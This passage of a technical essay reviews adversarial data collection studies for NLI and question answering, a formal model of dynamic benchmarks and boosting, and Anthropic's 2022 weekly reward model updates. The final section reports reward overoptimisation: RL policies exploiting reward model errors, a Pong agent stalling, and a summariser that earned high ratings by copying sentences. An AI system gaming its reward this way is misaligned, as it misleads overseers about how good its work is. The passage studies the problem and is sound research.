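Adversarial questions helped a lot on the adversarial tests, which came from an earlier project. The last four columns are from MRQA, a collection of twelve datasets on subjects from biomedicine to trivia. On eleven of the twelve, RoBERTa did better after training on ordinary questions than on the ones that had fooled BERT. The exception was DROP, whose creators had also collected it adversarially and which requires a lot of arithmetic. BERT showed the same pattern, doing significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the twelve, often by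 more than ten points, although its scores varied widely between training runs.

The middle row, which is the most informative, covers questions written by people trying to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. On the adversarial tests, these questions were about as useful as the successful ones alone, and they were clearly better on the other tests. Keeping only the successful questions therefore seems to make the data worse.

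One reason may be that successful questions cover a narrower range. Each validation set had 1,130 questions, of which 368 began with "when" or "who" in the ordinary set, compared with 285 in the random set and 209 in the successful set. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so writers had a financial reason to avoid them. Bad labels are another likely reason. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions, and in ANLI's later rounds verifiers failed to confirm about half of the apparent model errors.

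Kiela and colleagues advise developers to mix adversarial data with ordinary data, but Kaushik's results suggest that this doesn't reliably help. When Kaushik's team added the successful adversarial questions to RoBERTa's original 23,100 training questions, RoBERTa's score fell on ten of the twelve MRQA datasets. Adding the matched ordinary questions instead raised it on eight. BERT started with much lower scores and usually gained from either kind.

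Adversarial data can help more widely if developers use it to generate synthetic questions. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, trained a question generator on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary questions, used it to generate a much larger set, and filtered or relabelled the results. Adding this set improved accuracy on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets and cut the rate at which people could fool the model from 17.6% to 8.8%. The weak results in the randomised study may therefore come more from small, narrow and noisy samples of adversarial questions than from adversarial collection itself.

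### The twenty-round design

Kaushik's workers attacked models that never changed, so one who found a trick that fooled BERT could reuse it on later passages and collect the bonus each time. Retraining the model between rounds should prevent this, and over enough rounds the data might cover most of what makes the task hard.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They returned to NLI and simplified it to two labels, so that a hypothesis either follows from the passage or doesn't. Their starting model was a RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER. They used only ten passages, all from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and collected data in three arms:

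- In the ordinary arm, writers saw no model.
- In the fixed-model arm, writers tried to fool the starting model in every round.
- In the updated-model arm, writers tried to fool a model that the team retrained after each round.

Each arm ran for 20 rounds of 550 examples, a total of 11,000, or about 1,100 per passage. Writers in the two adversarial arms earned a bonus for fooling the model. The label checks were much stricter than Kaushik's. The team kept an example only if three out of three people, or four out of five, agreed on its label.

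For the main test, experts wrote 1,000 examples about the same ten passages without a model in the loop, trying to cover a wide range of inferences. The team dropped 21 of them. People scored 93.2% on the test.

The results are easier to interpret than ANLI's because the passages stayed the same and nobody chose the test items for having fooled a particular model. But the experts knew the NLI literature and may have preferred the kinds of difficult inference that adversarial writers also look for. If so, the test favours adversarial data somewhat more than a sample of everyday language would.

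### What twenty rounds achieved

For the first four rounds, the ordinary data produced the better model. After that, the adversarial data did. After 20 rounds, the model from the updated arm made 26% fewer errors on the expert test than the model from the ordinary arm. The updated arm's accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the ordinary arm. The gap is roughly 54 test items, too many to be due to chance.

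A three-round experiment would have favoured ordinary data. This is a reason for caution about short studies, including Kaushik's single round, but round sizes differ greatly between these projects. All 20 rounds of one arm contain about a quarter as many examples as ANLI's second round, so the early deficit of adversarial data may be due to too few examples. A model may learn less about a passage from a few hundred hard, unusual hypotheses than from a few hundred plain ones, and the hard ones may become more useful once it has learned the basics.

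Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. With equal budgets, the ordinary arm would have about twice as many examples at every point, so the adversarial data would take longer to catch up and might not do so within 20 rounds.

Adversarial collection may not always take this much extra effort. *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (Kiela, 2022), a talk on this line of research, gives results for question writers who had help from a generative model trained on adversarial data. When the answer was suggested as well, the median time per question was 43.8 seconds and 6.08% of questions were verified errors, compared with 56.3 seconds and 0.63% for ordinary collection. The task was different, but the results suggest that most of the extra effort goes into thinking up attacks, which a model can help with.

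### Fixed and updated models

The adversarial data had more varied vocabulary and sentence structure than the ordinary data, and fewer shortcuts. When Wallace and colleagues trained hypothesis-only classifiers, accuracy was 75.4% in the ordinary arm, 69.3% in the fixed-model arm and 69.7% in the updated-model arm.

Facing a model clearly made the writers leave fewer clues. Updating the model made no difference to this measure, although updating ought to matter most for shortcuts. In the fixed-model arm, writers can keep using a giveaway word against its usual label until it becomes a clue to the opposite label. In the updated-model arm, retraining should correct for the reversal and writers should lose the advantage, so this arm should have had fewer clues.

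Both figures are also well above chance if the two labels were equally common. After 20 rounds of people trying to fool a model trained on the examples from all earlier rounds, the hypothesis alone still revealed a good deal about the label. We can't tell from this single score whether the same clues survived or new ones replaced them, so it is consistent with relocation but doesn't demonstrate it.

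The team also used each arm's data to train ALBERT, a model with a different architecture that had played no part in the collection. This is the cleanest comparison of the three arms, because none of the writers had been trying to exploit ALBERT's weaknesses.

| ALBERT's training data | Accuracy on the expert test |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 69.1 |
| Plus ordinary arm | 83.1 |
| Plus fixed-model arm | 84.6 |
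| Plus updated-model arm | 85.8 |

The arms rank in the order that advocates of dynamic collection would predict, and the scores show that the data is useful for more than patching one particular model. But the differences between the arms are small. Ordinary examples about the ten passages raised ALBERT's accuracy by 14 points, and having writers face an updated model added another 2.7. For RoBERTa, it added about 5.5 points, so perhaps half of the advantage was specific to the kind of model the writers had been attacking. This is roughly what Phang's results on adversarially filtered data would predict.

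The fixed and updated arms differ by 1.2 points, or about 12 test items, which could easily be due to chance. This difference is still the best available estimate of what retraining between rounds adds for a model outside the loop, and it is much smaller than one would expect from the headline figure of 26%.

### Beyond the ten passages

Wallace and colleagues also tested their models on HANS, the word-overlap test, and on the "mismatched" part of MultiNLI, which covers kinds of text absent from MultiNLI's training data. On both, the models from all three arms scored about the same as the starting model. The large improvement on the ten passages after twenty rounds did not measurably carry over to either test.

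The starting model was trained partly on MultiNLI, so it may have had little left to gain on that test. The HANS result is more worrying, because HANS tests reliance on word overlap. This was a well-known weakness, and a writer who noticed it could have exploited it repeatedly to earn the bonus.

ANLI did little better, though it has far more passages and about fifteen times as many examples, so having only ten passages may not explain the result. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa-large on various combinations of NLI data and tested each resulting model on HANS. They also introduced their own dataset, WANLI, built without adversarial writers. They selected MultiNLI examples on which a model's confidence had varied during training, had GPT-3 write new examples on the same pattern, and paid people to label and occasionally revise them.

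| Training data | Examples | HANS | ANLI | BIG-Bench NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.1 | 32.4 | 64.7 |
| MultiNLI plus ANLI | 556,000 | 77.9 | 53.8 | 71.1 |
| ANLI alone | 163,000 | 80.6 | 55.2 | 77.1 |
| MultiNLI plus WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0 | 36.8 | 70.8 |
| WANLI alone | 103,000 | 89.3 | 41.1 | 85.2 |

Adding ANLI to MultiNLI did not change the HANS score. Training on WANLI alone raised it by 11 points, so the same model could do better on HANS with suitable data. ANLI may not have helped because its adversarial examples were about other things. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 58% of ANLI examples require outside knowledge or additional facts, whereas HANS tests sentence structure and requires almost none.

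ANLI did help on BIG-Bench NLI, a group of four entailment tests from a larger benchmark, so its benefits weren't confined to adversarial items. The result on HANS also doesn't hold for every model and training method, since reinforcement learning on ANLI raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the word-overlap items.

In the table, training on WANLI alone raises the HANS score by 11 points, but training on WANLI and MultiNLI together raises it by only 4. ANLI shows a smaller effect in the same direction. Models learn the word-overlap shortcut from MultiNLI, and adding new examples seems to counteract it less well than leaving MultiNLI out. Keeping the old training data, as ANLI's developers did, preserves what a model learned in earlier rounds, including shortcuts.

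WANLI has shortcuts of its own, but they are weaker than MultiNLI's and mostly different. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size; guessing would give 33%. Apart from "not" and "no", the words that give away the label in WANLI are mostly new, such as "second" and "was".

### Did it converge?

In the updated-model arm, the fooling rate fell over the rounds. This is better evidence of search convergence than ANLI provides, because the passages and rules didn't change. The rate may also have fallen because writers ran short of ideas for the same ten passages. But the model's results on the expert test confirm that it was improving, so that can't be the only cause.

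Whether test accuracy converged depends on the test. On the expert test, which used passages the model had trained on, the updated-model arm moved towards the human ceiling. It closed a little over a third of the gap between the ordinary arm and people, ending 8.8 points below human accuracy. On HANS and MultiNLI it showed no progress and no visible harm, though an overall HANS score can hide one shortcut weakening while another strengthens, as happened with Qwen.

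Kaushik's results and Wallace's are therefore more similar than they seem. In both experiments, adversarial data helped on a test that shared the collected data's adversarial style or its passages, and brought little or no benefit on most other material. Wallace's data at least did no harm on that other material, possibly in part because the labels were checked more strictly. Optimum convergence doesn't apply here, since nobody trained a policy to exploit the NLI model.

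The team stopped after 20 rounds because performance was beginning to level off, a point they had set out to reach. Kiela, one of the four researchers, lists "some hope of achieving saturation" among the reasons for using only ten passages, along with being able to afford many rounds. The plateau shows that another round of 550 examples would have improved performance very little. It also shows that a long series of rounds needn't collapse or go in circles, which some critics of Dynabench had feared. The plateau came long after the third round, when progress stalls in a formal model published later.

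It is much weaker evidence that the process had nothing left to give. Each round added the same number of examples to a growing pile. The second round doubled the training data from the arm, while the twentieth increased it by about 5%. Suppose that accuracy rises by $c$ points every time the data doubles. The gain from round $n$ is then

$$c\,\log_2\frac{n}{n-1}$$

With $c = 2$, round 2 adds two points and round 20 adds 0.15, which is one or two items on the expert test. Another 20 rounds would still add two points in total, as would the 40 after that, until the model reached a ceiling. On a graph, though, the scores would appear to have plateaued by round 20.

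The plateau could also have several causes, and the results don't show which one applied. RoBERTa may have been too small to do better, and ALBERT's slightly higher score on the same data suggests that this was part of it. The writers may have run out of tricks while the model still had other errors to find, in which case new writers could have quickly raised the fooling rate again. The rate appears to have jumped in this way when Dynabench opened its fourth NLI round with new passages and a new interface. Having new writers attack the final model, on the same ten passages and then on ten new ones, would have been a cheap way to find out.

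## A formal model in which progress stalls after three rounds

The plateau in the twenty-round study could have come from a small model, tired writers or too little data. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) excludes these problems from its mathematical model by assuming that annotators find every error and label it correctly, and that developers never run short of examples. Errors can still persist, because retraining a classifier on its latest mistakes may make it misclassify examples it used to get right.

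### How the model works

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of all the items that a classifier should handle, and suppose that some classifier gets every one of them right. Training starts from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_0$, which stands for ordinary data collection and may contain very little of some kinds of item. The process then repeats these steps:

1. Developers train a classifier $h_t$ that errs on at most a share $\epsilon$ of the current training distribution, $\mathcal{D}_t$.
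2. Annotators return $\overline{\mathcal{D}}_t$, which is the whole error set of $h_t$: every item in $\mathcal{D}$ that it gets wrong, in natural proportions.
3. Developers mix the starting distribution with all the error sets found so far, in equal parts.

$$\mathcal{D}_{t+1} = \frac{1}{t+2}\left(\mathcal{D}_0 + \overline{\mathcal{D}}_0 + \dots + \overline{\mathcal{D}}_t\right)$$

A classifier that is right on 95% of items could still get every passive sentence wrong if passives are rare enough, so a low $\epsilon$ is not enough by itself. The process is worthwhile only if it brings the error on $\mathcal{D}$ far below $\epsilon$.

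Shirali and colleagues count the first training run as a round, although no annotator has seen a model by then. Their three rounds therefore produce three classifiers but include only two collections of errors, whereas ANLI collected errors in all three of its rounds.

### If the learner is perfect

Suppose first that $\epsilon = 0$, so each classifier is right on everything in its training distribution. That distribution contains all the earlier errors, so no classifier repeats a mistake that an earlier one made. If developers keep three classifiers and take a majority vote, at most one of the three is wrong on any item. Writing $R_{\mathcal{D}}$ for the share of $\mathcal{D}$ that a classifier gets wrong,

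$$R_{\mathcal{D}}\big(\mathrm{maj}(h_0,h_1,h_2)\big) = 0$$

The result requires that the learner can represent the true classifier, that the starting data contains only items that occur in $\mathcal{D}$, and that developers mix the data in equal parts.

Guarantees are harder to make for a single classifier. Each one with an error above $\alpha$ uses up a new part of $\mathcal{D}$ larger than $\alpha$, so there can be at most $1/\alpha$ of them. With $\alpha$ at 1%, up to 100 classifiers could be bad, at any point in the sequence. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that a randomly picked classifier has an error of 1% or less therefore takes 2,000 rounds.

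The Dynabench team's claim that annotators will fix any bias "in the limit" rests on roughly this reasoning, which fails once the learner is allowed a few mistakes.

### An example with 1,000 items

In an example with 1,000 equally likely items, the starting distribution matches the true one and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The first classifier gets 100 items wrong, and the annotators find all of them. Mixing the starting distribution equally with these errors gives each of the 100 a weight of 0.0055 (half of 0.001 plus half of 0.01) and every other item a weight of 0.0005.

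The second classifier may misclassify items that carry up to a tenth of the total weight. If it errs only on items the first classifier got wrong, it can miss at most 18 of them, and the error rate falls from 10% to 1.8% or less. But it could also get all 100 of those items right and misclassify 200 that the first classifier got right. The error rate then doubles to 20%, although the classifier meets the same standard. A team that tested it only on the first round's errors would find no mistakes.

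In that second case, the annotators return the 200 new errors and the next mix has three parts:

| Items | Weight of each, second classifier's training | Weight of each, third classifier's training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 that the first classifier got wrong | 0.0055 | 0.0037 |
| 200 that the second got wrong | 0.0005 | 0.0020 |
| 700 others | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

The third classifier can repeat 50 of the 200 errors, since 50 × 0.002 uses up its allowance of 0.1. Two of the three classifiers are now wrong on those 50 items, so the majority vote is wrong on 5% of the total. That is half the original error rate. The vote corrects all the original errors, but it gets 50 items wrong that the first classifier had right.

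### What three rounds guarantee

For an imperfect learner, Shirali and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\mathcal{D}}\big(\mathrm{maj}(h_0,h_1,h_2)\big) \le 11\epsilon^2 + 8\epsilon\, d(\mathcal{D}_0,\mathcal{D})$$

The last term measures how much the starting distribution differs from the true one, based on how often two classifiers disagree on each. If that difference is at most about $\epsilon$, the whole bound is $O(\epsilon^2)$, meaning at most a constant times $\epsilon^2$. The other conditions are the same as before, except for the perfect learner.

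The number 11 comes from adding up the overlaps between the classifiers' errors. The vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong. The first classifier's errors make up half of the second's training distribution, so the second can repeat at most a share $2\epsilon$ of them, and their errors overlap by at most $2\epsilon^2$. By the same reasoning, the third classifier's errors overlap with the first's by at most $3\epsilon^2$ and with the second's by at most $6\epsilon^2$.

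The bound is loose. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ it is 11%, worse than the 10% that a single classifier achieves without any annotators, and it improves on a single classifier only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.09. The bad sequence in the 1,000-item example has an error of $6\epsilon^2/(1+2\epsilon)$. This is 5% at $\epsilon = 0.1$ but only about 0.06% at $\epsilon = 0.01$, so three rounds help much more if the learner is already good.

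### Why further rounds may not help

The guarantee for a majority vote does not extend to the latest classifier. With equal mixing, the starting distribution makes up all of the first training set, half of the second and a third of the third. Each classifier is allowed an error of up to $\epsilon$ on its own training set, so its error on the starting distribution can reach $2\epsilon$ for the second classifier, $3\epsilon$ for the third and $(t+1)\epsilon$ in general. In the 1,000-item example, the third classifier could have misclassified 300 items that both earlier ones classified correctly.

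This is a form of forgetting, even though developers never discard any data. The old items have too little weight to force the learner to keep getting them right. Keeping every old test set, as the Dynabench team recommended, would reveal this problem but not prevent it.

Developers could instead reserve a fixed share of the mix for the starting data. If the starting data always makes up half the mix, the latest classifier's error on that data can never exceed $2\epsilon$. Some experimental evidence supports this remedy. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), which uses an automatic method to select adversarial examples, reports substantial improvements from mixing in a moderate amount of original data, with the best results at a mixing ratio of about one quarter. Developers who retrain a reward model must also choose how much weight to give earlier comparisons.

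Better mixing can't remove the floor, though. For any number of rounds from three upwards, any mixing proportions and any weighting of the votes, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which

$$R_{\mathcal{D}}\big(\mathrm{maj}(h_0,\dots,h_{L-1})\big) \ge \frac{\epsilon^2}{8}$$

Here $L$ is the number of classifiers, and $\Omega(\epsilon^2)$ means at least some constant times $\epsilon^2$. The bound holds when $1/\epsilon$ is a whole number and the learner is flexible enough to label some set of $8/\epsilon^2$ items in every possible way. A companion theorem gives a similar bound for some very simple types of classifier, so this much flexibility isn't essential.

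With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the construction uses 800 equally likely items. Each of the first 20 classifiers gets one item wrong that every classifier gets wrong, and 19 that no other classifier gets wrong. The common item makes up only 5% of each 20-item error set, so a classifier can miss it every time and stay within its 10% allowance.

After 20 rounds the errors can start to repeat. The 20 error sets share the training weight, so at least one has no more than 5% of it. A new classifier can repeat that whole set and stay within its error allowance. This can continue forever, and the vote will always be wrong on the common item, which is one in 800, or $\epsilon^2/8$.

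Each retraining relocates errors, fixing 19 of the latest 20 and introducing 19 others. The annotators' fooling rate stays at 2.5% throughout, so the search does not converge, and the old errors eventually return. The construction proves that progress can be cyclical even with annotators who find every error.

"Stalls after three rounds" slightly overstates the mathematical result. The upper bound for three rounds is 88 times the lower bound for any number of rounds, so later rounds could still cut the error substantially without contradicting either bound. The theorems rule out a guarantee that further rounds will lower the error to a smaller power of $\epsilon$, such as $\epsilon^3$.

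### Boosting and the hierarchical design

The floor is surprising because boosting is a well-known way around it. Boosting methods train a series of classifiers, each concentrating on the earlier ones' mistakes, and combine them. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that boosting can turn a learner only slightly better than guessing into one with arbitrarily low error.

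Schapire's construction also uses three classifiers and a majority vote, but it chooses their training data differently. The second classifier trains on a distribution that puts half its weight on items the first got right and half on items it got wrong. The third trains only on items where the first two disagree, so it acts as a tiebreaker.

Apply this to the 1,000 items, with a learner that again errs on 10% of its training weight. The first classifier is wrong on 100. If the second is wrong on 20 of those, both are wrong on 20 items and they disagree on 80, of which the third gets 8 wrong. The vote is wrong on 28. If the second is instead wrong on 180 new items, the first two disagree on 280, the third gets 28 of those wrong, and the vote is again wrong on 28. In general, the error is at most

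$$3\epsilon^2 - 2\epsilon^3$$

Here it no longer matters whether the second classifier's errors are old or new. The procedure can also treat each majority vote as an improved classifier and combine three of those. The error falls from 10% with one classifier to 2.8% with three and about 0.23% with nine.

Shirali and colleagues applied a similar recursion to adversarial data collection. In their hierarchical design, developers run a block of three rounds and take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Annotators then look for examples that this vote, rather than a single classifier, gets wrong. Developers add those examples to the starting mix for a second block. After a third block, a final vote combines the three block votes. If the starting distribution matches the true one, the error is at most $543\epsilon^3$, and in the worst case it is at least $\epsilon^3/2$.

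The final error bound is $O(\epsilon^3)$ instead of $O(\epsilon^2)$, but it is tighter than the old bound only when $\epsilon$ is below about 2%. When $\epsilon$ is 1%, the bound is 0.054% after nine rounds, compared with 0.11% after three.

In Schapire's recursion, a second layer squares the error again, to order $\epsilon^4$. Shirali and colleagues had hoped for the same result but didn't get it, apparently because the annotators in the second block still report errors in their natural proportions. The items that the first vote got wrong are rare in the whole distribution, so they receive little extra attention. A third layer would take 27 rounds, more than anyone has run. The blocks also have to run one after another, since annotators working in parallel might find the same weaknesses.

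A further alternative is to build the correction into the model instead of the dataset, adding a new classifier to a weighted sum each time. Analysed in the same way as AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, the error after $t$ updates is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(1-2\epsilon)^2\,t}{2}\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, twenty updates bring the error below 0.2%, and it keeps falling towards zero. AdaBoost does this by giving more weight to items the combined model keeps getting wrong. In the 800-item construction, the common item's weight would grow until a classifier had to get it right. But developers would have to calculate a weight for every item in the domain and sample accordingly, which isn't feasible for human language.

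### What happens when some labels are wrong

So far every item has had a correct label. Now suppose a share $\delta$ of items have random labels, perhaps because annotators disagree about them. No classifier can be right on more than about half of these items, so they will be overrepresented in every error set, and retraining can't remove them.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have random labels and $\epsilon$ is 1%. The first classifier errs on about 25 of those 50 items and at most 10 of the other 950, so at least 71% of its errors are on randomly labelled items. If the next training distribution is an equal mix of the original distribution and these errors, randomly labelled items make up at least 38% of it, compared with 5% of the original. A better learner makes the imbalance worse. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1%, the minimum share rises to 51%.

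Shirali and colleagues prove that if $\delta$ is greater than $\epsilon$, randomly labelled items make up at least a constant share of the training distribution for a number of rounds proportional to $\delta/\epsilon$. The guaranteed share shrinks over the rounds because later classifiers may also make more genuine errors. While the noise dominates, accuracy on everything else counts for less in training.

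Boosting has the same weakness. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) describes AdaBoost's sensitivity to random label noise as well documented. The feature that lets AdaBoost escape the floor also causes this sensitivity, because a good model keeps getting mislabelled items "wrong". According to *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009), AdaBoost's penalty for such an item grows exponentially as the model becomes more confident in its answer, while the penalty in LogitBoost, a later method, grows roughly linearly. Both papers also cite a proof by Long and Servedio that random noise can mislead any boosting algorithm in a broad class that includes AdaBoost and LogitBoost.

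Real adversarial datasets do contain more disputed labels. *NOPE* (2021), a paper on presuppositions in English, compared annotator agreement across datasets. Annotators were unanimous on 58.3% of SNLI examples, 58.2% of MultiNLI and 41.6% of ANLI, and reached no majority on 2.0%, 1.8% and 13.0%. Some of the extra disagreement is because ANLI's examples are harder, and a hard example can still have a right answer.

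The theorem assumes that nobody checks the labels, but people did check them in both ANLI and the twenty-round study. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, the checks removed 30% of hypotheses in the ordinary arm, 35% in the fixed-model arm and 37% in the updated-model arm. A team willing to discard over a third of its data can probably avoid much of the concentration. Checking doesn't help with errors that the checkers share, and those could still build up from round to round.

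### Simulations on images and sentence pairs

The lower bound comes from a specially built sequence of classifiers, so Shirali and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces anything like it. They used CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small images in ten categories, and 50,000 examples from SNLI. For each dataset, they trained a base classifier and kept only the examples it got right, so that at least one classifier could label all the remaining examples correctly. They then trained a series of new classifiers of the same design, giving more weight to earlier errors after each round. The computer could identify every error, so no people were involved.

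In 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the majority vote's error levelled off above zero. On CIFAR-10, runs that were doing badly tended to keep doing badly even after extra rounds.

Shirali and colleagues also measured how closely each run resembled their constructed sequence. For each pair of classifiers, they took the items that both got wrong and calculated the share that the majority vote also got wrong. In the constructed sequence, this share is 100% for the first 20 rounds when $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

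| | CIFAR-10, at round 4 | SNLI, at round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the similarity score with final error | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Correlation of the vote's current error with final error | 0.18 (not significant) | −0.27 (not significant) |

The pattern of shared errors was therefore a much better early warning than the error rate. Developers could run a similar check on real systems by tracking which items successive models all get wrong.

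The simulations are some evidence that the error floor can occur in practice, but the classifiers were tiny. The image model had 40,000 parameters and the language model 120,000, compared with about 355 million for RoBERTa-large, which the twenty-round study used. The base versions of the image and language models reached only 73% and 68% accuracy on their own training data. The simulations also did not include classifiers trained without reweighting for comparison, so they don't show how much the adversarial rounds helped before the error levelled off.

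### How well the model fits real data collection

The stalling theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a bad sequence of classifiers can satisfy the rules, but it doesn't show that training will usually produce one. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a later summary from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives a roughly accurate description of the result when it states that progress "can stall after a few iterations".

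A second difference is that the positive results apply to a majority vote, whereas ANLI's developers and the twenty-round team both tested the newest model, trained on the pooled data. The theory's guarantee for the newest model weakens every round, but ANLI's results were better than the guarantee. After three rounds of collection with the data mixed equally, the guarantee would allow the error on the starting data to quadruple. Nie and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 90.9% on SNLI and from 86.7% to 85.6% on MultiNLI, and that RoBERTa's hardly changed.

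One likely reason is that the starting data kept much more weight than it would have in an equal mix, since SNLI and MultiNLI together have almost six times as many examples as ANLI. Real learners' errors also don't tend to fall where they would do the most harm.

Real annotators also find only some of the errors. Shirali and colleagues argue that assuming perfect annotators strengthens their negative results, since the process can stall even with ideal help. This is mostly right, but incomplete searching adds a further problem because errors that nobody finds never enter the training data.

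However, strategic annotators might do better than the formal model's idealised ones if someone gave them a record of past failures and paid them to use it. The idealised annotators report every error in proportion to how common it is, and the constructed sequence depends on this, because the one permanent error stays hidden among 19 temporary ones. A person who noticed that every version of a trained model failed on the same item could write many examples like it and force the next version to learn it.

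The twenty-round study doesn't contradict the theorem. Its updated-model arm kept improving well past the third round, but one successful run can't disprove that bad runs are possible. The formal model also treats each training distribution as fully known and keeps $\epsilon$ fixed, whereas Wallace and colleagues kept adding examples about their ten passages. This extra data was probably the main source of improvement, and it would lower $\epsilon$.

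The plateau at the end of the study does not confirm the theorem either. The best model was wrong on 15.6% of the expert test. If that figure is a rough guide to $\epsilon$, the theoretical floor is about 0.3%, far below where the model levelled off and also below the 6.8% error rate of the people who took the test. The three-round guarantee of at most 27% error is too loose to explain the plateau. At error rates this high, the theorem is consistent with almost any outcome, and the plateau more likely has causes that Shirali and colleagues excluded by assumption.

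## Anthropic's weekly reward model updates in 2022

Before researchers applied learned rewards to language, they found that policies exploited these rewards, and they dealt with the problem by collecting new labels during training.

### Early and continuous feedback

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Policy training, labelling and reward model training ran at the same time, so people kept judging recent behaviour.

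To see whether this mattered, the team also collected all the comparisons at the beginning. A program labeled these comparisons using the true score, so rater error can't explain the results. The policies did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same volley going indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues' explanation is that a policy encounters different situations as it improves, so a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward.

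Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison for text, using GPT-2, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In the offline version, raters judged only samples from the original model. In the online version, they also judged samples from the policy as it trained, and the team fitted the reward model 20 times during the run, each time on all the labels collected so far.

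For continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 labels worked equally well either way. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, raters preferred the online model's version for 64% of Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% of news articles. The size of this advantage is uncertain because, in the same tests, a model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 for only 40% of Reddit posts.

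All this relabelling also produced a summariser that copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and nobody had told the raters to penalise it. But Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were just checking for copied sentences because it was quick, in which case relabelling would have reinforced the copying. They admit that they missed the problem, partly because continuous collection made quality control harder.

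Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting data in batches instead, and freezing the reward model while the policy trains. Anthropic and Meta both later collected data this way.

### The weekly cycle

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic trained a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. This is now a historical case, from some months before the release of ChatGPT. Crowdworkers talked to the assistant, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one. In separate red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The data came in three parts:

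| Data | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several replies from the starting model (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Successive RLHF policies | 22,000 | None |

The team collected the online data in a roughly weekly cycle for about five weeks and added each round's comparisons to the existing data.

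By the end, online comparisons made up about 19% of the helpfulness data, so the earlier data still had most of the weight. If the starting data and each later collection had been weighted equally, as in the mix that Shirali and colleagues analysed, the starting data would have had a sixth of the weight after five collections of errors.

Every policy restarted from the same base, a model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to behave as if its prompt contained examples of helpful conversations. The reward models also started afresh each time. Wolf and colleagues later tested choices like these in simulation. A restarted policy can't carry an old exploit over in its weights, so the exploit returns only if the new reward model still overrates it. The new reward model also has to guide the policy from mediocre replies to good ones, which McKinney's learned rewards failed to do. Anthropic's base data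 probably helped with this because it covered mediocre replies.

Policy training tends to make a model's replies less varied, which would also narrow the new data. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by giving crowdworkers several policies at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

### Why high scores were unreliable

Anthropic's reward model for helpfulness was well calibrated overall, meaning that its score differences matched how often people preferred one reply to the other. It was worse at telling two good replies apart. Among pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as Bai and colleagues raised the threshold.

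Some of this is inevitable, since two excellent replies are harder to rank than an excellent one and a poor one. But the reward model had also been trained on few excellent replies, and policy training pushes replies into that high-scoring range. The team hoped each new policy would supply more excellent replies for training the reward model.

The final reward model, trained on all the data, was right on 74% of test pairs from the base data, 70% from rejection sampling and 67% from the online data. It was least accurate on replies from the RLHF policies, even after training on thousands of comparisons of them. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that better replies are harder to rank. That is plausible, but the same figures could arise if the policies had learned to write replies that only looked good to the reward model.

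### Two checks on the reward model

In one test for overoptimisation, which needed no new human ratings, Anthropic split the data from before the weekly cycle in half and trained a reward model on each half. It then trained a policy against one reward model and scored the policy with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the higher score, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors the other model didn't share. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

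The test can miss errors that both reward models share, as the paper acknowledges. This is a serious limitation because both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers judging the same models. The team also ran the test only on the earlier data, so the results can't show whether weekly updates delayed the divergence.

Anthropic's KL penalty gave little protection against the reward model's errors. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1. The limited length of training probably did more to keep the policy away from the worst errors.

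The team paid crowdworkers to compare versions of the final online policies from different points in training. The reward model predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the discrepancy arose because the prompts used for the prediction differed from the conversations that crowdworkers actually had. Scoring those conversations instead brought the prediction closer to the crowdworkers' choices, but some discrepancy remained.

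This comparison is the closest the paper comes to measuring optimum convergence, and it shows that the reward model probably still overrated its policy after about five weeks of updates. Bai and colleagues report it only for the final policies, so the gap may have narrowed, widened or stayed the same over that time.

### Online and ordinary data at equal size

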